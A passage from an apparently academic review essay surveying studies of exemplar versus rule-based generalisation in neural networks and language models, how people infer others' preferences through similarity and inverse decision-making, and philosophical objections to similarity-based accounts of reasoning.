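| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner favours. In the zero-shot condition, only colour differs between the labels, and both a rule learner and an exemplar learner should answer "dax". After partial exposure, a rule learner still uses colour, because diamonds appear with both labels, but an exemplar learner has evidence for either label, because the green circle it is tested on shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measured exemplar bias as accuracy after zero-shot training minus accuracy after partial exposure.

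They first checked the measure on artificial points with two features. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored zero, and a kernel method that compares points by distance scored high. A small neural network scored in between, and wider networks had a stronger exemplar bias.

Researchers trained a small language network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the word "film" as an irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84 percent of test reviews of one sentiment that contained it. When the network had also seen "film" in half the training reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy on the same kind of test fell to 30 percent. The extra reviews made "film" look like part of the other category, even though they didn't contradict what the network had learned about sentiment.

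Photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. A network had to classify blond men as male or female, although its training pictures included no blond men. It was right about 75 percent of the time when Dasgupta and colleagues left blond women out of the training pictures, but only about 60 percent when they included them. A simple sensitivity to misleading correlations would not explain this drop, because other training sets with the same correlation between the relevant and irrelevant features did much less harm.

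Adding past cases to a collection can make it less representative of a new case if the added cases share the wrong features with it. The networks were fairly small, though, and Dasgupta and colleagues could not say in general which properties of a network produce the bias.

### New words in a language model

English speakers turn adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness", as in "availability" and "selfishness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues used this variation to study GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public, in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024).

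They fitted two psychological models to the words in that text. One learns rules, such as "add -ity after -tive", and the other is Nosofsky's exemplar model. Each came in two versions, one counting every distinct word once and the other counting every occurrence of it. The team then invented fifty adjectives with each ending, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and compared the models' choices with GPT-J's. The table gives the percentage of matching choices:

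| Ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Exemplars, distinct words | Exemplars, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

All four versions make the same choices on the regular endings, so those endings can't distinguish between them. On the variable endings, the exemplar model that counts occurrences matched GPT-J best. For the invented word "pepulative", for example, the rule model chose "-ity", while GPT-J and this exemplar model preferred "-ness". Among the closest real words, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

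Hofmann and colleagues' description of this as a much better match seems too strong. For "-ive", the exemplar model's lead over the rule model that counts occurrences is under three percentage points and not statistically significant. The evidence for exemplars is stronger for "-ous", but even there the exemplar model failed to predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices.

The team's other evidence comes from real words. GPT-J was more confident of nouns that appeared often in training than of rare ones, for all ten endings tested, including the most regular. If it formed words like "selfishness" by a rule, their frequency shouldn't matter. This is good evidence that GPT-J stores information about individual words, but weaker evidence against rules, because a network could remember common words and still apply a rule to words it has never seen.

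When 22 English speakers judged the invented adjectives, the exemplar model that counts each word once matched them best, and GPT-J and the later GPT-4 both did worse on the variable endings. The difference between counting words and counting occurrences also matters outside grammar. If a user has declined the same weekly meeting fifty times, her secretary may count that as one habit, while a program that counts occurrences counts fifty reasons to decline anything similar.

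### Reasoning in steps

The network described so far answers in one go, but current language models often write out intermediate steps first. This could let them do more than match whole cases, because a problem may be new as a whole even though every step in it is familiar. For example, a model that has written "A is the same project as B, and B is the same as C" can compare A and C much more easily.

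*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that the two are ends of a spectrum. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the next token depends on only a few recent ones, the model can learn short transitions and join them into sequences it has never seen. If it depends on a long stretch of earlier text, the model has to rely on recognising patterns in that whole stretch.

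Joining transitions helps because there are far fewer transitions than solutions. Suppose a solution passes through ten stages with three possible states at each, and any state can lead to any state at the next stage. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 solutions but only 9 × 9 = 81 transitions. Nadgir and colleagues proved that the expected number of random examples needed to cover a share 1 − ε of the solutions is at most the number of transitions divided by ε. Here, covering 95 percent would take at most 1,620 examples on average. When they trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences of this kind, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of transitions. Some networks learned over 95 percent of the possible sequences from a tiny fraction of them.

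This worked only when the transitions were visible in the text. When the researchers disguised the same sequences by relabelling tokens differently at different positions, the networks needed many more examples and did not find the simpler underlying structure.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote down each operation and the resulting equation, and its accuracy was 97.3 percent. A second wrote down only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", and reached 58.7 percent, hardly better than the 56.4 percent of a third version that gave the answer directly. In the second version, 16.6 percent of correct answers followed incorrect steps, so the written steps were a poor guide to how it had reached those answers.

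The version that wrote every equation seemed to work from the latest one. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it tended to solve the new equation and ignore the earlier ones. This made it fragile in another test, where they replaced the model's next operation with a random one 30 percent of the time, which changes the route but not the solution. It got 190 answers right, while the version that wrote only operations got 428. Its accuracy also fell on problems with more than twelve operations, the most it had seen in training, so learning the steps did not let it solve arbitrarily long problems.

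A test with stories suggests that the benefit comes from tracking the situation and not just from writing more. The model had to say where a character would look for an object that someone else had moved. Versions of the model that recorded the relevant beliefs and locations after each event got 86.6 percent right. Versions that restated each event and described only what it changed wrote answers about as long but got 43.8 percent right.

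For larger models, Nadgir and colleagues had only indirect evidence. They limited Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the question and the most recent part of their own reasoning, about a tenth of its usual length. Both kept roughly 90 percent of their normal accuracy on school arithmetic problems and 80 percent on a harder mathematics test. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model kept 80 percent and the smaller one 65. When the 14B model saw a random selection of its earlier tokens instead of a similar number of recent ones, it solved almost none of the mathematics problems. These models evidently need mostly recent context to continue their reasoning, but each step could still match similar steps in their training data.

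## How people infer what someone else wants

People seem to infer what someone else wants in two ways. Sometimes they rely on similarity, assuming that others like what they like themselves, or that someone will enjoy what people with similar tastes enjoyed. At other times they use inverse decision-making, working out which preferences would have made a person's choice likely. Because this can work even on a choice unlike any the observer has seen before, it fits the first premise of the argument from similar cases less well than relying on similarity does.

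### Starting from our own tastes

If you know nothing about a stranger, your own favourite is a reasonable guess at which of two snacks she would pick. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) studied how such guesses change with evidence. Thirty-one hungry people first bid for snacks, which revealed their own preferences. They then tried to learn which snack an earlier participant, their "partner", had picked from each of twenty pairs. They saw each pair thirty times, and after every guess they got feedback marking one snack as the right answer. This feedback was correct 80 percent of the time.

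People made more mistakes on pairs where their partner's taste differed from their own. This gap in mistakes was largest at the start, but it remained in the last ten rounds for each pair, when practice had stopped improving their scores.

Tarantola and colleagues explained this by two separate influences. The first is on what people believe before they see any evidence. In the team's model, this starting belief is

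P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·Δv))

where P is the probability that the partner chose a particular snack, Δv is how much more the guesser bid for that snack than for the other one, and β is how strongly her own taste affects the belief. If β·Δv is 1, she starts out 73 percent sure that her partner shares her taste. But evidence should soon correct her if she is wrong. Each time the box marks the other snack, the odds in its favour become four times as large, so after three such marks in a row she should be 96 percent sure of it.

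A mistaken starting belief therefore can't explain errors that persist after twenty rounds. The second influence is on the choice itself. When people gave an answer that their evidence didn't favour, they more often chose the snack they themselves liked. A model with both influences predicted answers and response times better than a model with only one.

Another thirty people did the same task without being told that the right answers were somebody's choices. Their own tastes affected their guesses in much the same way. Part of the effect therefore seems to be a general tendency to pick what we like when we are unsure, so people who project their tastes onto others may not be reasoning that others are like them. The people who knew they had a partner did better on their first guesses, apparently because they also considered which snacks are popular. Someone who loves Polo Fruits can still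 know that most people prefer a Twix, as 90 percent of the participants did.

The influence that Tarantola and colleagues call beneficial in their study's title had only a small benefit. In simulations, learners with the biases they observed scored 0.69 percentage points higher on average than learners with no bias. Most of the gain came early, before the learners had much evidence. The biases helped because tastes overlapped. For the average pair of snacks, about 70 percent of people bid more for the same one. When the simulated partners had random tastes, the same biases lowered the scores. Projection is a poor guide to people with unusual tastes. It may also be hard to get rid of, so a secretary who hates early meetings might keep declining them for an employer who likes them.

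### Borrowing from people with similar tastes

You can also guess what someone will like from what other people liked. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, point out that recommender systems do this when they suggest films or music based on many users' ratings. The paper compares the methods of early recommender systems with strategies a person could use among friends.

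Their example is Sofia, who is deciding whether to watch *Batman* or *Fantastic Four*. She and five friends have rated other films from 1 to 5, and her friends have already seen both of these:

| Film | John | Linda | Bob | Mary | Lou | Sofia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superman | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Spiderman | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| X-Men | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Batman | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | ? |
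| Fantastic Four | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | ? |

Analytis and colleagues measure similarity of taste by the correlation between two people's ratings, which is 1 if the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. On the three films that Sofia has seen, her correlation is 1 with Bob, 0.98 with John, 0.93 with Linda, 0.16 with Mary and −1 with Lou. She could use these figures in several ways, or ignore them:

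| Strategy | Estimate for Batman | Estimate for Fantastic Four | Sofia picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the closest match (Bob) | 2 | 2.5 | Fantastic Four |
| Average the two closest (Bob and John) | 3.5 | 2.25 | Batman |
| Average everyone except Lou, whose taste is opposite | 3.25 | 2.63 | Batman |
| Average everyone | 3.2 | 2.6 | Batman |
| Use her own rating of the most similar film | 3 | 2.5 | Batman |

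Copying Bob, averaging the two closest friends and averaging everyone are all versions of nearest neighbours, a method that averages the ratings of the k most similar people. Here k is 1 for Bob alone and 5 for the whole group. Kozierok and Maes's scheduling program also used nearest neighbours, but its neighbours were a single user's past situations.

The last strategy in the table is closest to the exemplar models of categorization, because Sofia compares a new film with films she remembers. The friends who loved *Batman* tended to like *Spiderman*, so she uses her 3 for *Spiderman* as her estimate for *Batman*. Likewise, she uses her 2.5 for *Superman* as her estimate for *Fantastic Four*.

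Sofia and Bob have both rated only three films, so she can't tell whether he has her taste or just happened to agree with her. His ratings match hers exactly, which makes him look like the obvious person to copy, but John's are almost as close, and John gave *Batman* three more points than Bob did.

### When similarity beats the average

Analytis and colleagues tested these strategies on data from 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. They divided the people into random communities of 250. For each person, they used between 5 and 75 jokes to estimate how similar her taste was to that of the others in her community. They then tried to predict which joke she would find funnier in each of the 300 possible pairs from another 25 jokes. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times.

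With only a few shared jokes, the best strategies were to average everyone, or everyone whose taste was positively correlated with the person's own. After about 15 jokes, weighting people by similarity or averaging the ten most similar people worked better than averaging everyone. The averaging strategies were best for more than four fifths of the people at the lowest level of experience, but for only a tenth at the highest.

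Copying only the closest match was almost never anyone's best strategy, even after 75 jokes. The closest match among 249 people will often be someone who agreed with you partly by luck. Averaging several similar people reduces this problem because their lucky agreements are unlikely to skew the prediction in the same direction. The best number of people to average was about 100 when experience was lowest and about 30 when it was highest.

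How soon similarity becomes useful also depends on the person. The average rating predicted more than 70 percent of choices for people with very typical tastes, but did worse than chance for people whose tastes ran against the majority's. These people benefited from finding similar others even when they had rated few jokes. For some of the most typical people, relying on similar others never predicted better than the average rating. Analytis and colleagues suggest that similarity may take longer to become useful in real life, because friends already tend to resemble each other, so choosing among them helps less.

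A simulation like this shows which strategies would work, but not which ones people use. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) studied which ones people use, through a computer game played by 150 adults in the UK. Players collected yellow and purple gems and earned more points for one colour than for the other. Each player watched two simulated characters, one that always went for yellow gems and one that always went for purple. The player then had to choose between two paths without seeing which gem lay at the end of either, but could see which path each character took.

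In 126 of the 144 cases analysed, the player took the same path as the character who shared her taste. If players had copied at random, this would have happened about 72 times. In two further experiments, players had to rely partly on visible signs of a character's group. They considered what those signs indicated about the group's tastes in that situation, and a simple habit of copying their own group did not explain their choices.

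This is good evidence that people can pick out someone with similar tastes and follow her. But the characters were perfectly consistent, so two or three observations left little doubt about what they liked, and we can't tell from the game whether people know when to stop trusting a match like Bob and use the average instead. Analytis and colleagues also describe experiments by Gershman's team, in which people seemed to infer groups with shared tastes from others' choices and to give more weight to opinions from the relevant group.

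### Working backward from a choice

The players in the gem game had to work out which gem each character liked before they could copy anyone. This was easy because each character chose between only two gems and always took the same one. Most choices are harder to interpret. Someone who buys a bag of four candies may love one of them or just want a lot of candy.

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* offers a model of how people deal with this. It begins with a rule for how preferences lead to choices. Each item has a value to the chooser, called its utility, and an option is worth the sum of the utilities of the items in it. The chooser tends to take the best option but does not always do so. If option j has total utility Uⱼ, the probability that she takes it is

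P(option j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all the available options. An observer who sees the choice but not the utilities can reverse the rule with Bayes' rule:

P(utilities given choice) = P(choice given utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice)

Here P(utilities) is what the observer believed about the chooser's preferences before seeing the choice, and P(choice) is the probability of the choice, averaged over all the preferences the chooser might have. A choice is strong evidence of a preference when that preference would make the choice much more likely than this average.

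Suppose we want to know how much someone likes candy X. Every other candy has a utility of 1 to her, and X has a utility of either 1 or 3, which we consider equally likely at first. The table gives the results for four different choices:

| What she took | What she passed up | Chance if X is worth 1 | Chance if X is worth 3 | Probability that X is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Four other candies, each offered singly | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
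| X and three others | One candy | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| X | One bag of four candies | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| X and one other | X and a different one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, she has five single candies to choose from. If X is worth 1, all five are equal and she takes X one time in five. If X is worth 3, she takes X with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + 4·exp(1)), or 0.65. The two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that X is worth 3 is now 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.20), or 0.76.

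We learn almost nothing from the second row because nearly anyone would take four candies over one. In the third row, she is unlikely to take X however much she likes it, but she is almost six times as likely to take it if she likes it strongly. In the last row, both bags contain X, so its utility cancels out and we learn nothing from her choice about how much she likes it.

These calculations don't use previous cases. The observer needs a general idea of how people choose and a starting belief about what they like. Similarity can still supply that starting belief. Tarantola and colleagues' participants based theirs on their own tastes, and Sofia could start with the average of her friends' ratings. A person can therefore use both methods on the same problem, and similarity matters most when she has seen few informative choices.

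### Do people's judgements follow the model?

The researchers tested the model by giving 85 university students a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made. One group saw choices between bags of candy and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X. The other group saw choices between sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body and ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

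For the candies, the rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Both ranked the choice of X over a bag of four candies highest. The students ranked the choice of X and three other candies over a single candy just above the thirteen choices that give no information about X. The model's only clear error was to rank those thirteen equally. The students ranked the five cards with only one option lowest, perhaps because nobody on those cards had really made a choice.

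The researchers also tried using only part of Bayes' rule. If students had ranked each card by how likely the choice would be for someone whose favourite was X, the card showing a choice of X with three others would have been near the top. This ranking had a correlation of −0.51 with the students' ranking, so it was closer to the reverse of theirs. Ranking the cards by how surprising each choice was raised the correlation to 0.74. But this method gives a high rank to someone who picks one of four bags that all contain X, because each bag was unlikely to be picked. People evidently consider both how well a preference explains the choice and how likely the choice was anyway.

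The fit for shocks was a little worse, at 0.90, and the students agreed less with one another. This may be partly because "tolerates X" can mean either that someone tolerates shock X well or that she tolerates it more than the other shocks. If she accepts both X and A when she could have had only B, she must find both quite bearable, which is better evidence of the first meaning. Taking X when she could have had A or B is better evidence of the second, since she might do so even if she found all three terrible and X slightly less so.

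In a second experiment, 160 people compared pairs of choices, repeating a 1974 study by the psychologist Newtson. Newtson had proposed two principles. We should be surer that someone wanted X if the option she chose contained little else, and surer if she gave up a lot to get it. The principles can conflict. Suppose Rachel chooses candy X over two other single candies, while Lee chooses a bag containing X and A over two other bags of two candies each. Lee gave up more, but A might be the reason for his choice. Newtson's participants thought Rachel liked X more, which his principles could not predict.

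Under the inverse model, if every candy is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, the probability that X is worth 3 is 0.77 for Rachel and 0.73 for Lee. If we already know that every other candy is worth 1, the two probabilities are equal, because A then adds no more to Lee's bag than an extra candy adds to the others. The new participants also leaned towards Rachel. Their judgements went in the direction the model predicted in all eight comparisons, though the experiment was too small to test the predicted sizes of the differences.

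The third experiment tested whether people expect others always to choose what they like best. Thirty participants took repeated choices as stronger evidence of a liking. If they had expected others always to choose what they like best, seeing the same choice again would have told them nothing new. The model produces the same pattern because it allows for choices that don't match a person's preferences. With the utilities from the candy example, choosing X over one other candy raises the probability of a strong liking to 0.64, and doing so three times raises it to 0.85.

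This calculation assumes the three choices are independent. If someone set up a standing order for X and never thought about it again, three deliveries would be little better evidence than one. The observer has to know something about how the choices were made to know how many to count.

### Could simple cues do the same job?

People might rank the cards without any model of how others choose. They might have learned that certain features of a choice, such as a small chosen bag or a long list of rejected options, usually go with a strong liking. This would be closer to pattern matching, and one might train a program the same way, on examples of choices labelled with the chooser's preferences.

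The researchers listed ten such features, including Newtson's two, and fitted a weight for each to the students' average rankings. For the candies, all ten features together did worse than the inverse model, even though the researchers had not fitted that model to the rankings. For the shocks, two features were enough to do better than the inverse model.

Fitted weights can exploit accidents in the data, however, so the researchers also fitted the features on some of the cards and tested them on others. The average rank correlations on the new cards were:

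| Method | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse decision-making | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Weighted features | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Weighted features, with a penalty for large weights | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The inverse model is clearly better for the candies. For the shocks, the version that penalises large weights performs almost as well, so those results give little reason to prefer either method.

Average rankings can also hide what individual students did. Jern, Lucas and Kemp analysed the same two sets of rankings student by student in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011). For most students in the candy group, the feature method needed at least four features to match the inverse model's accuracy. For 14 of the 41 students whose rankings they analysed, a weighted sum of all ten features still did worse than the inverse model. Jern and colleagues concluded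 that the feature method is psychologically implausible because people would have to keep track of too many features.

That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers thought of the ten features themselves, and someone else might find a shorter list that works better. The students who judged shocks also varied a good deal. Jern and colleagues could sort 29 of them into four groups, each made up of students with similar rankings. The inverse model fitted two of these groups best, 20 students in all, but features fitted the other 9 students better. The evidence supports the view that inverse decision-making describes most people's judgements about pleasant things, but only some people's judgements about unpleasant ones.

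Hardly anyone multiplies probabilities while sorting cards, however well the model fits. Jern and colleagues suggest that people might approximate the answer by imagining a few possible sets of preferences and checking which would have led to the choice, but the experiments did not test this.

The model's choice rule also fails in some ordinary situations. Suppose a commuter drives to work when she could have taken a red bus. If driving has a utility of either 1 or 3 and the bus has a utility of 1, the probability that she strongly prefers driving is 0.64. If the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the rule counts it as a separate option that she turned down, and the probability rises to 0.70, even though the colour of the bus has no bearing on how much she likes to drive. The rule also adds up the values of separate items, which is wrong for a Blu-ray disc and a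 Blu-ray player, since neither is worth much without the other. The researchers note that other choice rules can handle such cases, but whoever applies the model has to know which rule suits the case.

### False beliefs and broken plans

The candy model allows for choices that go against a person's preferences, but it treats them as random, and many real mistakes follow a pattern. Someone may smoke every day while wanting to quit, and a model that treats her lapses as random will infer that she wants to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to show that a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values. Kozierok and Maes's program has the same limitation.

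Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for two kinds of systematic mistake. People can have false beliefs, for example that a closed restaurant is open. They can also make plans that they later abandon, because a reward seems much more attractive when it is close. The model represents this by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the wait and k is how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and d in days, 100 dollars now is worth 100 to her and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the 100. But 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.23 and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the thirtieth day comes.

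The main example is a man looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. He takes the shortest path to the café, which leads past one of the donut shops, and ends up eating donuts there. If he had wanted donuts from the start, he could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. If he preferred the café, he would have kept walking. A better explanation is that he set out for the café and gave in to temptation on the way. In that case, he must value the café more than the donuts, or he would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when he passed the shop.

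Another man walks to the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. His walk fits two different accounts of what he wanted. He may have avoided the donut shop because he knew he would be tempted. Or he may have gone that way to eat noodles, found the noodle shop closed, and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues asked people to explain these walks. One group of 120 people had already seen the man go to the café twice and knew that he had accurate information. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the first walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the second. Other people, who saw a single walk without this background, more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. The model's top three explanations were the same as people's in both cases. People evidently use what they know about someone's earlier choices and beliefs to decide what kind of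 mistake, if any, that person made.

Another experiment had a less clear result. Fifty people saw a man choose donuts on two days and the vegetarian café on a third, when he took the long way round to get there. Counting his choices would suggest that he prefers donuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because the detour suggests he was trying to avoid the donuts. Of the participants, 54 percent said he preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority agreeing with the model, but with fifty people we can't distinguish 54 percent from an even split. The result does show that many people inferred the opposite of what the count suggests.

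### Why behaviour alone is not enough

An observer who allows for systematic mistakes cannot tell what a person wants from behaviour alone. Behaviour depends on both what the person wants and how they turn wants into actions, and the observer sees only the behaviour. She can always change her account of the wants and still fit what she saw, as long as she makes a matching change to her account of the mistakes.

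The choice rule makes this easy to see. Add a number β that says how reliably the person picks what she likes, so that the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β·U). In the candy example, β was 1. Now compare two people:

- Anna values X at 3 and every other candy at 1, and her β is 1.
- Bea values X at −3 and every other candy at −1, and her β is −1.

Anna likes X best and tends to choose what she likes, while Bea dislikes X most and tends to choose what she dislikes. For both of them, β·U is 3 for X and 1 for everything else, so they choose X with the same probability from any set of options. No amount of watching their choices would reveal a difference. Asking them would not help either if we treat an answer as another action, because someone who reliably does the opposite of what she wants might also reliably say the opposite.

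We can't reject Bea's description for being more complicated than Anna's, because in this model it uses the same two parts with the signs reversed. Bea seems absurd because we know what people are like. If Anna and Bea were unfamiliar machines, we would have much less reason to prefer one description to the other.

People agree on many judgements about others that behaviour alone doesn't settle. Almost everyone would say that a man who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, that a drunk person is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans, and that a friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. The man, the drunk person and the friend would mostly agree too. A plausible explanation is that people understand others with much the same mental equipment they use to understand themselves, and that this equipment is similar across people. They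 would then share a model of people, which they use to decide which actions count as mistakes.

If this is right, we can rule out Bea by assuming that one human's view of what another wants is evidence about what the other wants. Without some such assumption, no amount of behaviour would be enough to infer what someone wants.

Agreement between observers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Two people who share a model of human nature will reach the same conclusion even where the model is wrong, so a second opinion adds less than an independent one would. Tarantola and colleagues' participants tended to lean towards their own tastes when inferring a partner's, which misled everyone whose partner had different tastes. The model does vary somewhat between cultures and individuals, though.

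Researchers who build programs to infer preferences face the same problem. Jern and colleagues assumed that people usually choose what they like. Evans and colleagues also allowed for people's false beliefs and impatience, and checked the program's conclusions against human judgements, reasoning that people are good at reading each other in simple, familiar situations. They list finding another standard as a priority for later work. Until someone finds one, a researcher who adjusts such a program until its conclusions look sensible is building in her own view of what people are like. A program that learns only from a record of accepted and declined meetings has no such view built in, and nothing in the record rules out a user like Bea.

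## The objection that human reasoning differs in kind

People dismiss a user like Bea because they have knowledge of what people are like that the scheduling program lacks. Many philosophers and psychologists think that human inference in general involves understanding causes, combining ideas by rules and considering how the evidence was obtained, and that comparing new cases with old ones could never amount to this. If they are right, the first premise of the argument from similar cases describes only part of what people do, and a learned system that matches patterns lacks the rest. Four arguments for this view have been especially influential, and each has a good reply.

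### Similar in which respects?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He thought we say nothing by calling two things similar unless we also say in which respects. At an airport, for example, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A spectator may compare them by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner.

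We can't measure how similar two things are by counting all the properties they share. Suppose belonging to any possible group of things counts as a property. Ten suitcases form 1,024 possible groups, including the empty one, and any two suitcases are both in exactly 256 of them. Two matching red suitcases therefore share no more properties than any other pair. To get degrees of similarity, we have to decide that some groups matter more than others, and Goodman's point is that the explanation then comes from this decision rather than from similarity itself.

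The reply is that people can learn which respects matter. An exemplar model represents the respects explicitly as attention weights, which a learner can adjust after each mistake. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, took Goodman's criticism seriously but argued that experience, context and the act of comparing fix the respects in systematic ways. For example, novices group physics problems by surface features, while experts group them by the principles needed to solve them. People also judge a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context is pets.

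Context can have this effect even when nobody mentions it. When people choose which of Paris, Berlin and York is most similar to London, most choose York. When the options are Paris, Liverpool and York, most choose Paris. People seem to give more weight to being a capital when two of the options are English cities that aren't capitals.

Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen, in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control, Part 2*, built a neural network that infers which features matter for comparing items from the items themselves. They trained it on 500,000 small episodes drawn from 293 objects and 385 features. In one episode, the network received a zebra and an elephant. It had to identify the feature that connected them in that episode, being found in zoos, and accept a lion but not a rat as another member of the group. After training, the network treats redness as relevant when given a robin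 and a cardinal, but not when given a robin and a crow.

The team then asked 50 people questions such as whether a category that includes sparrows and airplanes is more likely to include bats or penguins. Penguins are birds, like sparrows, but bats can fly, like both sparrows and airplanes. The median participant chose the item with the shared feature 84 percent of the time. A model with one fixed measure of similarity would choose the penguins.

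Goodman's criticism applies to neural networks as much as to people, so it doesn't show that the two differ. Learned weights are also only part of the answer to his question, because something has to supply the features to be weighed. Human raters supplied the features for Giallanza and colleagues' network, while a network trained on photographs has to find its own.

### Classifying by hidden causes

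Murphy and Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that people classify things by their theories of how the world works. In their example, a man at a party jumps into the swimming pool with his clothes on. Most of us would conclude that he is drunk, though we probably don't have "jumps into pools" on a mental list of what drunk people do. We call him drunk because that would explain what he did. Murphy and Medin also thought that two things often seem similar because we have already put them in the same category.

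In *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization* (1989), Rips tested whether judgements of category and similarity can differ. He asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, a size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Those asked which it was more likely to be tended to say a pizza, while others, asked which it was more similar to, tended to say a quarter. The likely reason is that quarters are all the same size, while pizzas vary. However, Smith and Sloman's *Similarity- Versus Rule-Based Categorization* (1994) reproduced the effect only when participants had to think aloud.

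Keil's experiments with children, in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), are harder to explain by appearance. He told them about a raccoon that doctors had shaved, dyed black with a white stripe and fitted with a sac of smelly liquid. He then showed them a picture of the result, which looked just like a skunk. Most five-year-olds said it was now a skunk, but by about nine, most children said it was still a raccoon. When Keil described a coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder, however, children of all ages accepted that it had become a bird feeder.

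A defender of similarity can reply that these experiments used too few features. For the coin, measuring distance relative to how much each category varies may be enough. Suppose quarters average one inch across with a standard deviation of 0.01 inches, and pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 4. A three-inch object is 200 standard deviations from the average quarter and only 2.25 from the average pizza. Someone could learn these averages and standard deviations by measuring many quarters and pizzas, without knowing anything about mints. For the raccoon, we could include its parents and internal organs as features and weight them heavily.

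Bhatia (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in minds and machines*, shows how far a large set of features can go. His subject was property induction, in which people hear that some things have an unnamed property and judge how likely it is that something else has it too. Bhatia's model describes each thing by 25,797 features, with a language model estimating how likely each feature is to be true of it. To judge whether robins share a property of crows and ravens, it adds the lists for crows and ravens and compares the total with the list for robins. The measure is the cosine, which is the dot product of the two lists divided by their lengths. Giallanza and colleagues give a small example with four features:

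- crow (0, 1, 0, 1) + raven (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0, 1)
- robin = (0, 1, 1, 0)
- cosine = 2 / (√5 × √2) = 0.63

Giallanza and colleagues ran this model with their own shorter list of features on 1,067 arguments from five earlier experiments. It predicted people's ratings about as well as their own network did. But it uses the features in the same way for every question, and people don't. They asked 29 people to compare arguments like these:

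- Robins have property X, so bees do.
- Robins and spiders have property X, so bees do.

Spiders are more like bees than robins are, so Bhatia's method rates the second argument higher. The median participant preferred arguments of the first kind 85 percent of the time, presumably because mentioning spiders suggests that the property has nothing to do with flying. The researchers chose pairs of arguments on which the models disagreed, so the result shows that a fixed measure can fail badly, but not how often it does.

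A more general problem with adding features is that if "has raccoon parents" counts as a feature and can have any weight, a similarity account can fit almost any result after the fact. We still need to explain how children come to know that parentage matters more than appearance for raccoons but not for coffeepots. Keil's younger and older children gave different answers about the raccoon, so they probably learn this, though the experiment can't show whether they learn it from examples or from being told. *The role of similarity in categorization* concludes that similarity can give at least a partial account of many categories, which seems fair on this evidence.

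### Systematic thought

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this systematicity and argued that it shows thoughts are made of separate symbols combined by rules, since someone who has the symbols and rules for the first thought also has them for the second. A neural network might learn to handle the first and not the second, so even if a particular network handled both, being a network would not explain why. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a symbol system, but then the symbols would explain the systematicity.

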